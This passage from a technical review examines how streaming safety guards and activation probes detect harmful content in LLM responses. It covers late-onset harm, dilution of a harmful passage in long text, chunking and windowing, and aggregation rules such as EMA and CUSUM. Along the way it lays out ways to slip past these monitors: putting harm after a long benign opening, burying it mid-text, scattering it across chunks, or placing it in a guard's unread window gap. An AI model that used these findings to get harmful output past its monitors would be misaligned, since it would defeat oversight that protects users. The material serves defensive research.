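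The 300 responses with human-marked onsets in *NExT-Guard* give a better reference point. For each response, the paper divides the position of the first alarm by the response's length and plots the results against the human marks. The early alarms of the Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream, which the paper attributes to keywords, cluster near the beginning. The prompt shortcut would produce the same pattern. But the paper also shows cases where Qwen3Guard-Stream raises a false alarm when given only the answer. Keywords must explain those cases, although both faults could easily be present.

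*NExT-Guard*'s own alarms follow the human marks more closely. Its method needs no token labels. It takes a guard trained on full responses and passes that guard's activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses them as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It then selects about 32 features that are reliably stronger in harmful responses than in harmless ones and adds up their weighted strengths at each token, so an alarm tends to come where the harmful content is.

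The comparison has weaknesses. Two distributions can have the same shape even if the alarms are early on some responses and late on others, and the paper doesn't report detection delays in tokens. On standard benchmarks, *NExT-Guard* averages an F1 of 84.3 on responses, against 77.0 for the best streaming competitor, but nearly all of that lead comes from one benchmark, SafeRLHF. On another, BeaverTails, it trails the competitor, 81.2 to 84.6.

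### Predicting harm before it appears

An early alarm is useful if the answer was going to turn harmful, because the guard can stop it before the user sees any harmful content. A guard that waits for the harm to start always lets some through. Several groups therefore train monitors to predict harm.

*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the monitored model's activations just after it writes the first token to predict whether the finished answer will be harmful. For each layer of the model, it selects the activations that best separate harmful from harmless answers and merges those that behave alike. A small classifier then uses the result, which in one setup was 648 numbers instead of 92,160. Across five benchmarks and two models, its F1 ranged from 63.7 to 83.1 and was the highest in nine of the ten combinations, even though some competing guards received the first ten tokens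 of text.

A model's activations can hold information about an answer that its opening words don't reveal. But this information may be fairly simple. Models often commit to refusing or complying in the first few words, and a classifier that detected this commitment would do well on harmful questions. The signal also generalizes poorly. When Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, average F1 ranged from about 42 to 72. When they applied the first-token classifier at later tokens, it held up on Llama-3.1-8B but weakened on Qwen3-8B.

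*AERIC* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether harm will begin within the next *H* tokens, a target better suited to late harm. If harm begins at token *o*, the label at token *t* is 1 when 0 ≤ *o* − *t* ≤ *H*, and 0 otherwise. In the roast guide, the label would be 0 through the long harmless opening and change to 1 only *H* tokens before the forbidden paragraph. The probe combines this forecast with two other scores. One lowers the alarm for supportive or cautious text, and the other is trained on safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. The probe adds 2.34% to response time, compared with 79.40% for Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B.

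The paper's tests provide less evidence about forecasting than its design would suggest. Its main measure is AUROC, the chance that a random harmful answer scores higher than a random harmless one, so random guessing would give 0.5. With Qwen3-8B as the monitored model, the probe reached 0.714 on a dialogue benchmark and 0.858 on one about harmful advice, while Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B reached 0.683 and 0.822. These figures use the score at the end of each answer, when there is nothing left to predict. The forecast alone reached 0.684 and 0.687, so the probe's other parts supplied nearly half of its gain over chance on the advice benchmark.

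A further test, again with Qwen3-8B, does measure early alarms. On 320 harmful requests, the probe raised an alarm within 64 tokens in 64.4% of cases, and about nine in ten of those alarms came within 8 tokens (57.5% of cases). The test does not label the answers, so an alarm on a refusal counts the same as an alarm on a harmful procedure. A monitor that only recognized harmful questions would produce similar numbers.

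*FreoStream* uses prediction to cancel false alarms. When its base guard flags a token, a second component summarizes how the answer will probably continue, reasons about that summary, and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". With GPT-4o as the protected model, this reduced wrongful blocking of harmless but sensitive requests from 28.71% to 7.20%. The attack success rate barely changed, from 12.03% without prediction to 12.51% with it, because a step that runs only after an alarm cannot catch harm that the base guard missed. Prediction could even cancel a correct alarm about late harm, if the second component reads 1,500 harmless words about cooking and predicts that the answer will continue the same way.

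### When the opening gives no sign

Suppose one in 1,000 roast guides with a given opening later turns harmful. The best possible forecast at that point is a 0.001 probability of harm. A threshold low enough to stop the harmful guide would also stop the other 999. Better training cannot change this, because the opening does not contain the information needed to tell them apart. The forecasting guard from Kavumba and colleagues has the same limit, because its training targets stay close to 0 during such an opening.

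A forecast can still help later in the answer, because the guard updates it with every token. Once the text starts moving toward harmful content, more of its likely continuations are harmful, so the score can rise before the harmful content is explicit, perhaps a sentence early. This requires the guard to follow the answer as closely at word 1,500 as at word 15.

Current training does little to prepare a guard for innocent questions whose answers turn harmful late. Kavumba and colleagues sample continuations only for unsafe prompts, because all the harmful answers in their data come from such prompts, so their guard is never trained on a harmful answer to an innocent question. In long answers, they also place training targets densely near the beginning and more sparsely afterwards. The guard stopped 92.6% of the Qwen Team's 813 harmful responses by the end of the first harmful sentence, but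 that sentence is usually the first in the response.

If an attacker's prompt causes a response to turn harmful late, reading the model's activations might give an earlier warning. The activations could reflect the cause before the text does, even if the prompt looks innocent. The results in *ForeSight* make this plausible, but Wang and colleagues took their prompts from general safety benchmarks and did not select for responses that turn harmful late.

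If a response turns harmful because of chance in how the model picks its tokens, there is no early warning. The model computes its activations from the prompt and the tokens so far. If two responses share a prompt and their first 1,500 words, their activations are identical up to that point, and no monitor can tell them apart until the words differ.

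## Why a small harmful passage is missed in a long text

Even after harmful words appear in a response, a guard can miss them if enough harmless text surrounds them. Chen and colleagues measured this dilution most thoroughly. They found that recall fell on average, but the effect differed greatly between guards.

### One passage in up to 32,768 words

Chen and colleagues took harmful and harmless samples from 17 public safety benchmarks and padded each with filler to total lengths that doubled from 256 words up to 32,768. They placed the sample at the start, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, or at the end. The filler came from English Wikipedia, and they removed every piece that any guard in a panel flagged. Each sample appeared once with random filler and once with filler on a related subject. This gave 19,200 prompts and 11,200 responses, or 30,400 texts in total.

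The study's 15 guards are 13 models, two of which ran in both a strict and a loose mode. The table shows the percentage of harmful texts that some of the guards caught. The averages leave out the loose modes.

| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 |
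| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, strict | 84.6 | 79.8 | 68.7 | 27.6 | 18.4 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Average of 13 models | 76.0 | 63.7 | 44.9 | 32.6 | 25.1 |

The roast guide is 3,000 words long, which puts it between the second and third columns. An average guard that checks the finished guide might therefore catch the forbidden paragraph about half the time.

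Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B perform almost equally well at 256 words, so a short-text benchmark would not have revealed the 50-point difference at 32,768. It isn't clear why GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B does better on long text. It reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, but so do GuardReasoner-8B and NemotronReasoning-4B, which fell to 44.5% and 14.6%. It is also the largest model in the group.

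Recall alone overstates how well some of these guards work. At 32,768 words, the 13 models flagged an average of 25% of the harmful texts, but also about 14% of the harmless ones. Some guards also stopped giving readable verdicts, which Chen and colleagues counted as errors. WildGuard-7B gave unreadable verdicts on 40% of the longest texts, which explains part of its sharp decline. The average falls steadily as texts get longer, but NemotronGuardV2-8B caught more harmful texts at 32,768 words (25%) than at 4,096 (17%).

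### Dilution or length

Padding a harmful passage with harmless text lowers the share of harmful words, but it also makes the text longer, and guards trained on short texts might fail for that reason alone. To test this, Chen and colleagues repeated each harmful sample until it was as long as the padded texts. Average recall on these repeated samples fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, a loss of 18 points, compared with 51 points when the rest of the text was harmless. Length alone therefore seems to explain about a third of the loss.

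Dilution accounts for only part of the remaining 33 points, because the control removes any effect of position along with the filler. Its text is made of copies, so harmful material appears at the start, in the middle and at the end, and the guard has many chances to detect it. Still, recall falls as the harmful sample's share of the words shrinks. The guards caught 83.5% of responses where the sample made up at least half of the text, and 33.6% where it made up less than 0.5%. For prompts, the figures were 73.7% and 31.7%.

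Guards' detection rates were about 2 to 4 points higher when the filler was on a related subject, and the effect was two to three times as large for responses as for prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the guard sensitive to risk. If so, a forbidden paragraph about chemistry is slightly harder to detect in a roast guide than in a chemistry essay.

### Where in the text guards miss it

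Guards caught harmful samples in prompts most often at the beginning and end, and least often in the middle. The gap between the ends and the middle grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. At 32,768 words, the advantage of the end also shrank, as recall there fell from 55% to 31%.

Responses follow a different pattern, which makes delayed harm harder to detect. Guards did best when the harmful sample came first, at every length. In the longer texts, they did no better with a sample at the very end than with one in the middle. Chen and colleagues think guards look for safety cues mainly at the beginning of a reply. Training data could cause this, since most harmful responses in corpora like that of Lenin and colleagues are harmful from the first token.

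### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues traced the failure inside six of the guards. All six are transformers, in which each position gathers information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Many small units, called heads, do this in parallel. A head gives each earlier token a score *s*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

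weight of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Since the total is fixed, every extra filler token takes some weight from the others. Suppose a harmful passage has *k* tokens, each scoring Δ higher than each of *n* filler tokens. The passage's share of the attention is:

share = *k* · exp(Δ) / (*k* · exp(Δ) + *n*)

With a score gap of Δ = 3, a harmful passage of *k* = 100 tokens gets 93% of the attention among 150 filler tokens and 6% among 32,000. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves more generally that, with a fixed gap, the weight on each important token shrinks roughly as 1/*n*, and that the gap must grow with the logarithm of *n* to prevent this. In the example, Δ would have to rise from 3 to about 8.4 to keep the share at 93%.

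Chen and colleagues measured attention within the guards from the last position of the input, where the guard forms its verdict. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the harmful sample's share of the attention, averaged over all heads and layers, fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. This was far less than the 128-fold growth in length, so the guards were still picking out the harmful sample to some extent. In the control, where the whole text was harmful, its share rose.

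The next step is the margin between the guard's scores for its two possible answers:

margin = score("unsafe") − score("safe")

A guard answers "unsafe" if the margin is above zero. As the filler grew, the average margin on harmful texts shrank in all six guards, and in several of them it fell below zero for many of the texts, changing the verdict to "safe". A guard that starts with a wide margin can lose much of it before missing any harmful text, which may partly explain why guards with similar scores on short texts fail at such different lengths. The margin did not generally shrink in the control, so the recall lost there probably has another cause, such as a limit on how much text a guard can handle.

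Chen and colleagues compared attention, margin and recall across the 48 combinations of guard and length. Even after they adjusted for length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, and 0.83 between margin and recall. They point out that these correlations are consistent with a causal chain but don't prove one.

Experiments on harmful texts of about 8,000 to 32,000 words tested directly whether the surrounding text makes guards miss the harmful sample. Hiding everything except the harmful sample and the guard's instructions raised recall, the share of harmful texts flagged, from 47.8% to 70.2%. Hiding the harmful sample and leaving an equal amount of filler visible lowered recall to 24.0%, so shortening the text helps only if the harmful part remains. Because guards labeled that 24.0% "unsafe" without seeing the harmful sample, the other recall figures may also include texts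 flagged for some other reason.

The other experiment changed only attention. Chen and colleagues selected the 5% of heads that most consistently favored the harmful sample over filler, which account for roughly 30% to 50% of all the attention the sample receives. Multiplying their attention to the sample by 2, 4 and 8 raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads slightly lowered it. This is good evidence that the selected heads contribute to detection. But 6.4 points is a small part of the lost recall, so either the rest of the network matters a great deal or attention is only part of the explanation.

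### Cutting the text into chunks

If a guard misses harmful words because they make up too little of the text, it can read less text at a time. Chunked detection cuts the text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard on each, and flags the whole text if it judges any chunk unsafe. The roast guide divides into 24 chunks of 128 words. The forbidden paragraph is 3% of the guide, but it would be 78% of a chunk if it fell inside one, and at least 39% of one chunk if a boundary split it.

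Chen and colleagues first run the guard on the full text and accept any alarm it raises. If it raises none, they run it again on chunks of the size that worked best in earlier tests for that guard, text length and type of text. This raised the average F1 of six guards from 64.9 to 82.0 on held-out texts, and from 40.2 to 79.4 at 32,768 words. On responses from two other benchmarks, padded with Wikipedia text, F1 rose from 51.8 to 78.5 and from 53.6 to 76.0. The benefit varied by guard. Averaged over five tests, NemotronGuardV3-8B gained 40 points and PolyGuard-7B gained nothing.

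The price is more false alarms, because every chunk is another chance for one. On the held-out texts, the false-positive rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. It gets much worse with a fixed chunk size:

| Text length | 64-word chunks | 128-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 21.8% | 17.8% | 14.2% |
| 4,096 words | 44.3% | 35.2% | 22.2% |
| 32,768 words | 75.5% | 57.7% | 34.9% |

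With 128-word chunks, the alarm rate rises from the shortest to the longest texts about as much as it would if each added chunk of filler had a 1-in-400 chance of triggering an alarm. A guard with that error rate would seem very accurate if tested on single chunks.

These rates don't transfer directly to ordinary traffic. Safety benchmarks include many harmless samples on sensitive subjects, which makes false alarms more common than they would be on ordinary text such as recipes. But the filler had already passed a panel of guards, so it was unusually unlikely to trigger one. In one of the padded response tests, false positives fell slightly, from 24.9% to 23.7%. The method never overrules an alarm from the full text, so the fall probably comes from verdicts that were unreadable before, not from more accurate classification.

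*AprielGuard* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow, reports a similar problem with Meta's small Llama-Prompt-Guard-2, tested on attacks in prompts. That guard accepts only 512 tokens at a time, so ServiceNow split longer inputs into overlapping chunks and kept the highest score. The guard wrongly flagged 17% of harmless items on public benchmarks and 71% on records of AI agents at work, some of them 32,000 tokens long. The agent records also differ in content, so chunking may not explain the whole increase.

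### What a chunk leaves out

A chunk can also lack the context needed to interpret it. If the five sentences that together make up the forbidden paragraph are scattered across the roast guide, each may land in a different chunk, where it gives a guard no reason to flag it. All 24 chunks can then be correctly judged harmless on their own, while the combined verdict is wrong. Smaller chunks make a short, plain passage easier to catch but make this failure more likely.

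Combining distant pieces is hard even for a model that reads the whole text. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) split harmful requests into incomplete fragments and spread them through long prompts. Most models refused a harmful request stated openly, even in a long prompt. They refused less often when they had to infer the request from the fragments, and longer prompts often reduced refusals further. The study tested whether chat models refuse, not whether guards detect harmful content, but a guard must also connect the fragments.

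Missing context can also cause false alarms. A paragraph that quotes an extremist leaflet may look like propaganda if the sentence introducing it is in the previous chunk. In the test by Chen and colleagues, splitting 256-word texts into four chunks raised the false positive rate from 14.2% to 21.8%, although texts that short had little dilution to reduce. Some of the increase comes from checking four chunks per text, each of which can be wrongly flagged, and some may come from lost context.

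When a text is split into chunks, the user's question is the easiest context to restore. Chen and colleagues define the text to be checked as the question followed by the response, so splitting it would leave the question only in the first chunk. An operator can put the question before every chunk with little extra computation. Anthropic's experience with answers that look innocent without the question suggests that this is worth doing.

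### Sharpening attention, or training on long texts

Attention-head sharpening keeps the text whole and changes how the guard distributes its attention across it. In the heads that favor harmful passages, it divides every attention score by a number τ between 0 and 1 before the softmax. With τ = 0.5, a score gap of 3 between the passage and the filler becomes 6. In the earlier example, with 32,000 filler tokens, this raises the passage's share of attention from 6% to 56%. The method doesn't require locating the passage first, because these heads already score it above the filler.

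Sharpening improved detection less than chunking did, but it also added fewer false alarms. F1 on the held-out texts rose from 64.9 to 76.4, with false positives at 21.9%. At 32,768 words, the best sharpening setting reached an average F1 of 56, while the best chunk size reached 78. Sharpening uses less computation at that length, about 1.8 times that of a single check, compared with 2.9 times for chunking. But it requires access to the guard's internals, so it works only when the operator has the model's weights.

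A fixed τ multiplies the gap by the same amount at every length, but the gap needed to resist dilution grows with length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) studies the same dispersion in models that search large collections of documents. It describes a softmax that multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the number of items, which matches the growth the theory requires. It also describes narrowing the collection to a shortlist first, which resembles chunking. The paper does not test either method on guards.

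Chen and colleagues considered only fixes that don't require retraining. ServiceNow, by contrast, trained its guard on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and tested it on 282 long items, such as incident reports and multi-turn conversations, with harmful material inserted at varying depths. The guard caught 96% of the harmful content with a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 78% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

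The 96% recall is weak evidence that long training texts help. Only about half of the 282 items are harmful, so a few more misses would lower it to 92%. *AprielGuard* reports long-text results only for its own guard, so the items may have been easy, and it doesn't break recall down by position.

### Reading a long response through windows

HaloGuard 2.0, the streaming guard from Lenin and colleagues, has a more basic difficulty with responses longer than its 2,048-token training limit. An earlier version missed harmful content placed after a long harmless stretch. To address this, HaloGuard 2.0 scores the start and end of a response in separate windows and uses the higher score where they overlap. With only one window, harmful content at the other end of the response could be missed. The developers estimate that the two windows together cover about twice the training length.

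Beyond that length, the two windows leave a gap in the middle of the response. The guard's input also includes a policy text and the user's question, which took up 512 tokens in the developers' speed tests. If each window has to fit within 2,048 tokens, that leaves 1,536 for the response, so two windows cover 3,072. The roast guide has about 4,000 tokens, so the guard would not read roughly 930 of them. That is seven paragraphs, including the sixteenth, which contains the forbidden text. The guard would miss that text because it never received it, not because of dilution.

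Closing the gap requires checking the whole response in windows, which should overlap because a boundary between two side-by-side windows can split a harmful passage. Astroware's earlier guard for prompts already works this way. According to *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, it reads long prompts in windows of 1,200 tokens, starts a new one every 256 tokens, and flags the prompt if any window is unsafe. Any passage of up to 944 tokens therefore fits inside at least one window. A text as long as the roast guide would need 12 windows, so the guard would process about 14,400 tokens instead of 4,000. Starting a window every 600 tokens would roughly halve that and still keep any passage of up to 600 tokens in one piece.

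Overlapping windows have the same two weaknesses as chunks. More windows mean more chances for a false alarm, and harmful sentences farther apart than the length of one window never appear in the same window.

In a live stream, a window that always ended at the newest token would cover every token in turn, and a latching guard would keep any alarm it raised along the way. HaloGuard 2.0 can't simply slide a window like this because most of its layers compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory, with no simple way to remove old tokens. It would have to start new windows at intervals and run several at once.

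### From finished texts to streamed ones

Nearly all the evidence on long responses comes from texts that researchers assembled. When they insert a benchmark answer into an encyclopedia article, the text changes abruptly before and after it, whereas a model's own answer may move towards the harmful part gradually. The abrupt changes might make the passage stand out, or might lead the guard to treat it as a stray fragment. Chen and colleagues name the reliance on synthetic texts as a limitation. They repeated the test with other filler, and as the texts grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the average recall of six guards fell by 41 points in real chat conversations, 35 in computer code and 33 in Chinese Wikipedia text. The loss therefore isn't limited to English encyclopedia articles, although these other texts contain the same kind of abrupt change.

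The difference in timing matters more. Chen and colleagues report one verdict on each finished text, while a token-level guard scores the forbidden paragraph as the model writes it. Text after the paragraph can't weaken those scores, and a latch preserves any alarm. The guard also gets a separate chance at every token of the paragraph, so dilution should do less damage than it does to a single final verdict. (If a monitor averages its scores over the response, as some probes studied on Gemini do, later text can still dilute them.)

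When a token-level guard attends to everything so far, 1,500 words about cooking still compete for attention with the harmful paragraph that follows, just as filler does in a finished text. The closest match in the experiment is a harmful sample at the very end of a response, because all the filler comes before it and the guard gives its verdict right after it. Guards did no better there than in the middle of long responses, so judging right after the harmful words helped little.

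Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B is the only guard in the study built for streaming, and its fall to 18.4% recall may be a bad sign. A latching guard would judge a harmful sample at the start of a text before it met any filler, so its recall on those samples should not depend on the text's total length. If a fifth of the harmful texts have the sample at the start and the guard catches about 85% of them, those texts alone give an overall recall of 17%. On those assumptions, a latching guard that scored 18.4% would have missed almost all the harmful samples placed later. If the verdicts came from the score at the end of each text, we can infer much less from the same figure about how the guard would behave on a live stream.

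## How a monitor combines and forgets evidence

A token-level guard can score every word of a harmful paragraph correctly and still fail to stop it, because the decision to stop depends on the rule that aggregates the scores. Some rules give each of 1,500 earlier words about cooking as much weight as each harmful word that follows. Aggregation rules differ most in how fast they discard old scores. Discarding them quickly protects a monitor against a long harmless opening, but it also loses evidence when harmful tokens are far apart.

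### Six aggregation rules

Let *s*ₜ be the score of token *t*, positive if the token looks harmful and negative if it looks harmless. Each rule turns the scores so far into one number, and the monitor raises an alarm when that number reaches a threshold.

The whole-response mean gives every token the same weight:

*A*ₜ = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₜ) / *t*

The single-token maximum keeps only the highest score so far:

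*M*ₜ = max(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₜ)

A sliding-window mean drops everything older than the latest *w* tokens:

*W*ₜ = (sum of the latest *w* scores) / *w*

An exponential moving average (EMA) mixes each new score into the old average with a fixed weight α between 0 and 1:

*E*ₜ = α · *s*ₜ + (1 − α) · *E*ₜ₋₁

In an exponential moving average (EMA), each new token multiplies the weight of every earlier score by 1 − α. An EMA needs to store only one number between tokens, while a sliding window needs the last *w* scores.

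A gated recurrent state has the same form, but a small neural network picks the weight afresh at each token:

*h*ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ) · *h*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ · *c*ₜ

Here *h*ₜ, a list of numbers, is the monitor's memory. The network computes a candidate for the new memory, *c*ₜ, from the new token and the old memory. The gate *z*ₜ sets how much of the old memory the candidate replaces. A final layer turns *h*ₜ into a score.

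CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up the scores but never lets the total fall below zero:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ − κ)

The slack κ sets how high a score must be before it counts as evidence of harm. With κ = 0, any positive score raises the total and any negative score lowers it.

### After 950 harmless tokens

Suppose every harmless token scores −2 and every harmful one +2, and a response has 950 harmless tokens followed by 50 harmful ones. The mean at the end is −1.8, close to the −2 of a fully harmless response. The table shows how many harmful tokens in a row would trigger each rule after the 950 harmless ones, and whether the rule would ever trigger if the harmful tokens were spread out instead, one in every ten.

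| Rule | Threshold | Harmful tokens needed | Alarm at one in ten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response mean | 0 | 950 | No |
| Plain sum | 10 | 955 | No |
| Sliding mean, *w* = 16 | 0 | 8 | No |
| EMA, α = 0.1 | 0 | 7 | No |
| CUSUM, κ = 0 | 10 | 5 | No |
| Single-token maximum | 0 | 1 | Yes |

By the end of the opening, the EMA has settled at −2. After *n* harmful tokens it is 2 − 4 × 0.9ⁿ, which is −0.13 for *n* = 6 and 0.09 for *n* = 7. A longer opening can't push the EMA below −2, so it takes 7 harmful tokens to bring it above zero whether the opening has 950 harmless tokens or 95,000.

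CUSUM stays at zero throughout the opening, and five harmful tokens then raise it to 10. The plain sum is at −1,900 by the end of the opening, so it needs 955 harmful tokens to reach 10. The two rules differ only in that CUSUM cannot fall below zero, which prevents harmless text from building up a negative total that later harmful tokens would have to offset.

The whole-response mean has no such protection. Averaging in the last step of the calculation causes the same dilution that Chen and colleagues found to be the main reason guards miss harm in long texts.

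The maximum does best in the table because the example has no noise. Suppose instead that harmless scores were normally distributed with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. About 2.3% of harmless tokens would then score above zero, and the maximum would flag 90% of harmless 100-token answers. The mean of 16 such scores would almost never reach zero, because its standard deviation is only 0.25. This assumes that the errors are independent. If a recipe for curing meat uses the vocabulary of chemistry for a whole paragraph, dozens of neighbouring tokens may all score too high, and averaging over them won't help.

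### One harmful token in ten

A 1,000-token response with one harmful token in every ten has 100 harmful tokens, twice as many as the response with a single block of 50, yet its EMA never rises above −1.39. CUSUM rises to 2 at each harmful token and returns to 0 at the harmless token that follows.

An operator can slow this forgetting by lowering the slack. With κ = −1.7, a harmless token lowers the CUSUM total by 0.3 and a harmful one raises it by 3.7, so each group of ten tokens adds 1. The total passes 10 at the eighth harmful token, about 70 tokens after the first. But harmless text on a sensitive subject, with an average score of −1.6 instead of −2, would add 0.1 per token and trigger an alarm within about 100 tokens. The more thinly the harmful tokens are spread, the harder it is to choose a slack that detects them without flagging harmless text.

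Counting flagged tokens has a similar drawback. Li, Sheng and colleagues stop a response once their guard has flagged *k* tokens anywhere in it, and that count never falls. With *k* = 10, their rule would catch the thinly spread harm at the 91st token. But the guard's mistakes also add up. If each harmless token independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongly flagged, a harmless answer as long as the roast guide (4,000 tokens) would reach ten flags less than 1% of the time, but a harmless 10,000-token answer would do so 54% of the time.

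These adjustments all assume that some tokens score as harmful. If the forbidden paragraph is split into five sentences that are each harmless alone, a guard that judges them one by one gives every token −2, and no calculation on those scores can reveal the harm. Detecting it requires judging the sentences together, with either a guard whose scores reflect the meaning of the whole prefix or a separate model that rereads the response. When individual tokens do score as harmful, forgetting earlier scores helps the monitor catch harm after a long benign opening but makes it worse at catching harm spread thinly through the response.

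### The worst-case delay

Change-point theory is the branch of statistics that asks how quickly a detector can notice that a stream of data has changed. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a detector by its worst-case delay. If *o* is the onset and *T* the token at which the alarm comes, this is:

worst-case delay = max over *o* and *s*₁, …, *s*ₒ₋₁ of E[*T* − *o* + 1 | *s*₁, …, *s*ₒ₋₁, no alarm before *o*]

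The worst-case delay is the average number of tokens from the onset of harm to the alarm, given the onset and harmless opening that are worst for the detector. It suits delayed-harm attacks better than an ordinary average because the attacker tries to choose both the onset and the opening. In the noise-free example, the worst-case delay is 5 tokens for CUSUM and 7 for the EMA. It has no limit for the whole-response mean, since a longer opening always makes the delay longer. A position-robust monitor must at least have a finite, short worst-case delay.

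Lorden also proved that if a detector averages γ harmless tokens between false alarms, its worst-case delay can't be much less than ln γ / *D*. Here *D* is the average amount of evidence in one harmful token, formally the Kullback–Leibler divergence between harmful and harmless data. CUSUM comes as close to this limit as any rule can if each score is an exact log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the token's data are under harm than under no harm.

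*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the theory to a related problem, finding the token at which a model starts to make things up. Itkin estimated *D* at about 3.5 from 33 measurements per token, which puts the limit at 1.3 tokens for one false alarm per 100 tokens. That rate would produce about 40 false alarms in a harmless roast guide. Reducing it to one false alarm per 1,000 guides, which is 40,000 times rarer, requires a γ of about 4 million but raises the limit only to 4.3 tokens, so in theory a monitor would wait only about three tokens longer.

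Real detectors fall far short of this. Itkin compared several at the same rate of one false alarm per 100 tokens:

| Detector | Average delay on the onsets it caught |
|---|---|
| CUSUM with simple bell-curve models of the data | 41 tokens |
| Linear score for each token, no memory | 31 tokens |
| Nonlinear score for each token, no memory | 18 tokens |
| Recurrent network | 11–13 tokens |

The recurrent network works as a CUSUM with learned scores. Most of its lead over the linear score came from judging single tokens better, and about a quarter came from accumulating evidence over time. So an operator with weak token scores will probably gain more from improving them than from changing the aggregation rule. Every detector caught less than a third of onsets, and the delay rose to 56–66 tokens when Itkin included the missed ones. The made-up passages average about 11 tokens, so a typical alarm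 comes after the passage has ended. A forbidden paragraph of about 130 tokens gives a detector more time.

Classical theory also assumes that the data stay changed after the onset. One long harmful paragraph fits that assumption reasonably well, but when harmful sentences are scattered, the text keeps changing back to benign and CUSUM is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

Safety researchers have started to use CUSUM, though not yet on the tokens of a streamed response. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds up risk scores over the turns of a conversation, sets the slack to the average score of harmless conversations, and combines this with simulated continuations. On three benchmarks, the system warned on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied, with false-positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0%. CUSUM mainly helped by reducing false alarms.

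*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) describes a CUSUM that runs over the tokens of a prompt to detect a lasting rise in how unpredictable they are. After an alarm, the last point where the CUSUM's running total was zero estimates where the suspicious text began. A streaming monitor could estimate where harmful content began in a response the same way.

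### Gemini probes on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide the best direct comparison of aggregation rules on long texts. Their January 2026 study tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It ran the probes only on complete prompts, not on responses, so it doesn't show whether a probe could flag an answer partway through or how long detection would take.

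The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. For the long attacks, the researchers put a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last of several code repositories. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long prompts, and also chose the alarm thresholds using short prompts.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
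|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest value of an EMA | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, switched to maximum after training | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention in rolling windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The mean probe fails as in the toy example. The attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight in its average, but a softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so hundreds of thousands of code tokens together still outweigh a short request. In Kramár and colleagues' results, this probe flagged no harmless long prompts and missed most attacks, although they write that the softmax makes it trigger too often on long prompts.

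The exponential moving average (EMA) has α = 0.5, so the latest four tokens carry 94% of the weight. The probe takes the highest value the EMA reaches anywhere in the prompt. Because the EMA depends mostly on so few tokens, this is close to taking the maximum over single tokens, and a 900,000-token prompt creates about 900,000 chances for a false alarm.

The selected probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score. This keeps the harmful request from being averaged with distant code and makes a single stray token less likely to trigger an alarm. The published percentages for the EMA probe and the selected probe correspond to whole numbers out of 231 attacks and 812 harmless prompts. If those are the totals, the EMA probe missed 4 attacks and raised 110 false alarms, while the selected probe missed 7 and raised 10. The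 difference in missed attacks is too small to show which probe detects more.

The aggregation rule explains only part of the gap in false alarms. The selected probe also passes the activations through a small neural network first, and the study's linear probes seem to have been weak. On other classification tasks they reached a median AUROC of about 0.81, compared with about 0.94 for a logistic regression from earlier work. The researchers attribute this to training settings they had tuned for larger probes. Comparisons between rows with the same kind of training are cleaner. Replacing the mean with an EMA cut the linear probe's misses from 99.1% to 1.7%, and replacing the attention average with a maximum cut misses from 87.9% to zero. In both cases false alarms rose sharply, partly because thresholds that suit short prompts are too low for a maximum taken over a very long prompt.

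Training on long prompts also worked without changing the rule, but it cost 22 times as much because activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory. Training a monitor for responses on long examples should cost much less, since an answer as long as the roast guide is more than 200 times shorter than a million-token prompt.

A good result on long prompts does not carry over to other attacks. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that escalated over several turns and 42% of attacks that a model had rewritten as stories. The EMA probe missed 5% and 14% of these attacks, respectively, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, while the selected probe flagged 11%.

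### A probe trained to wait for the harm

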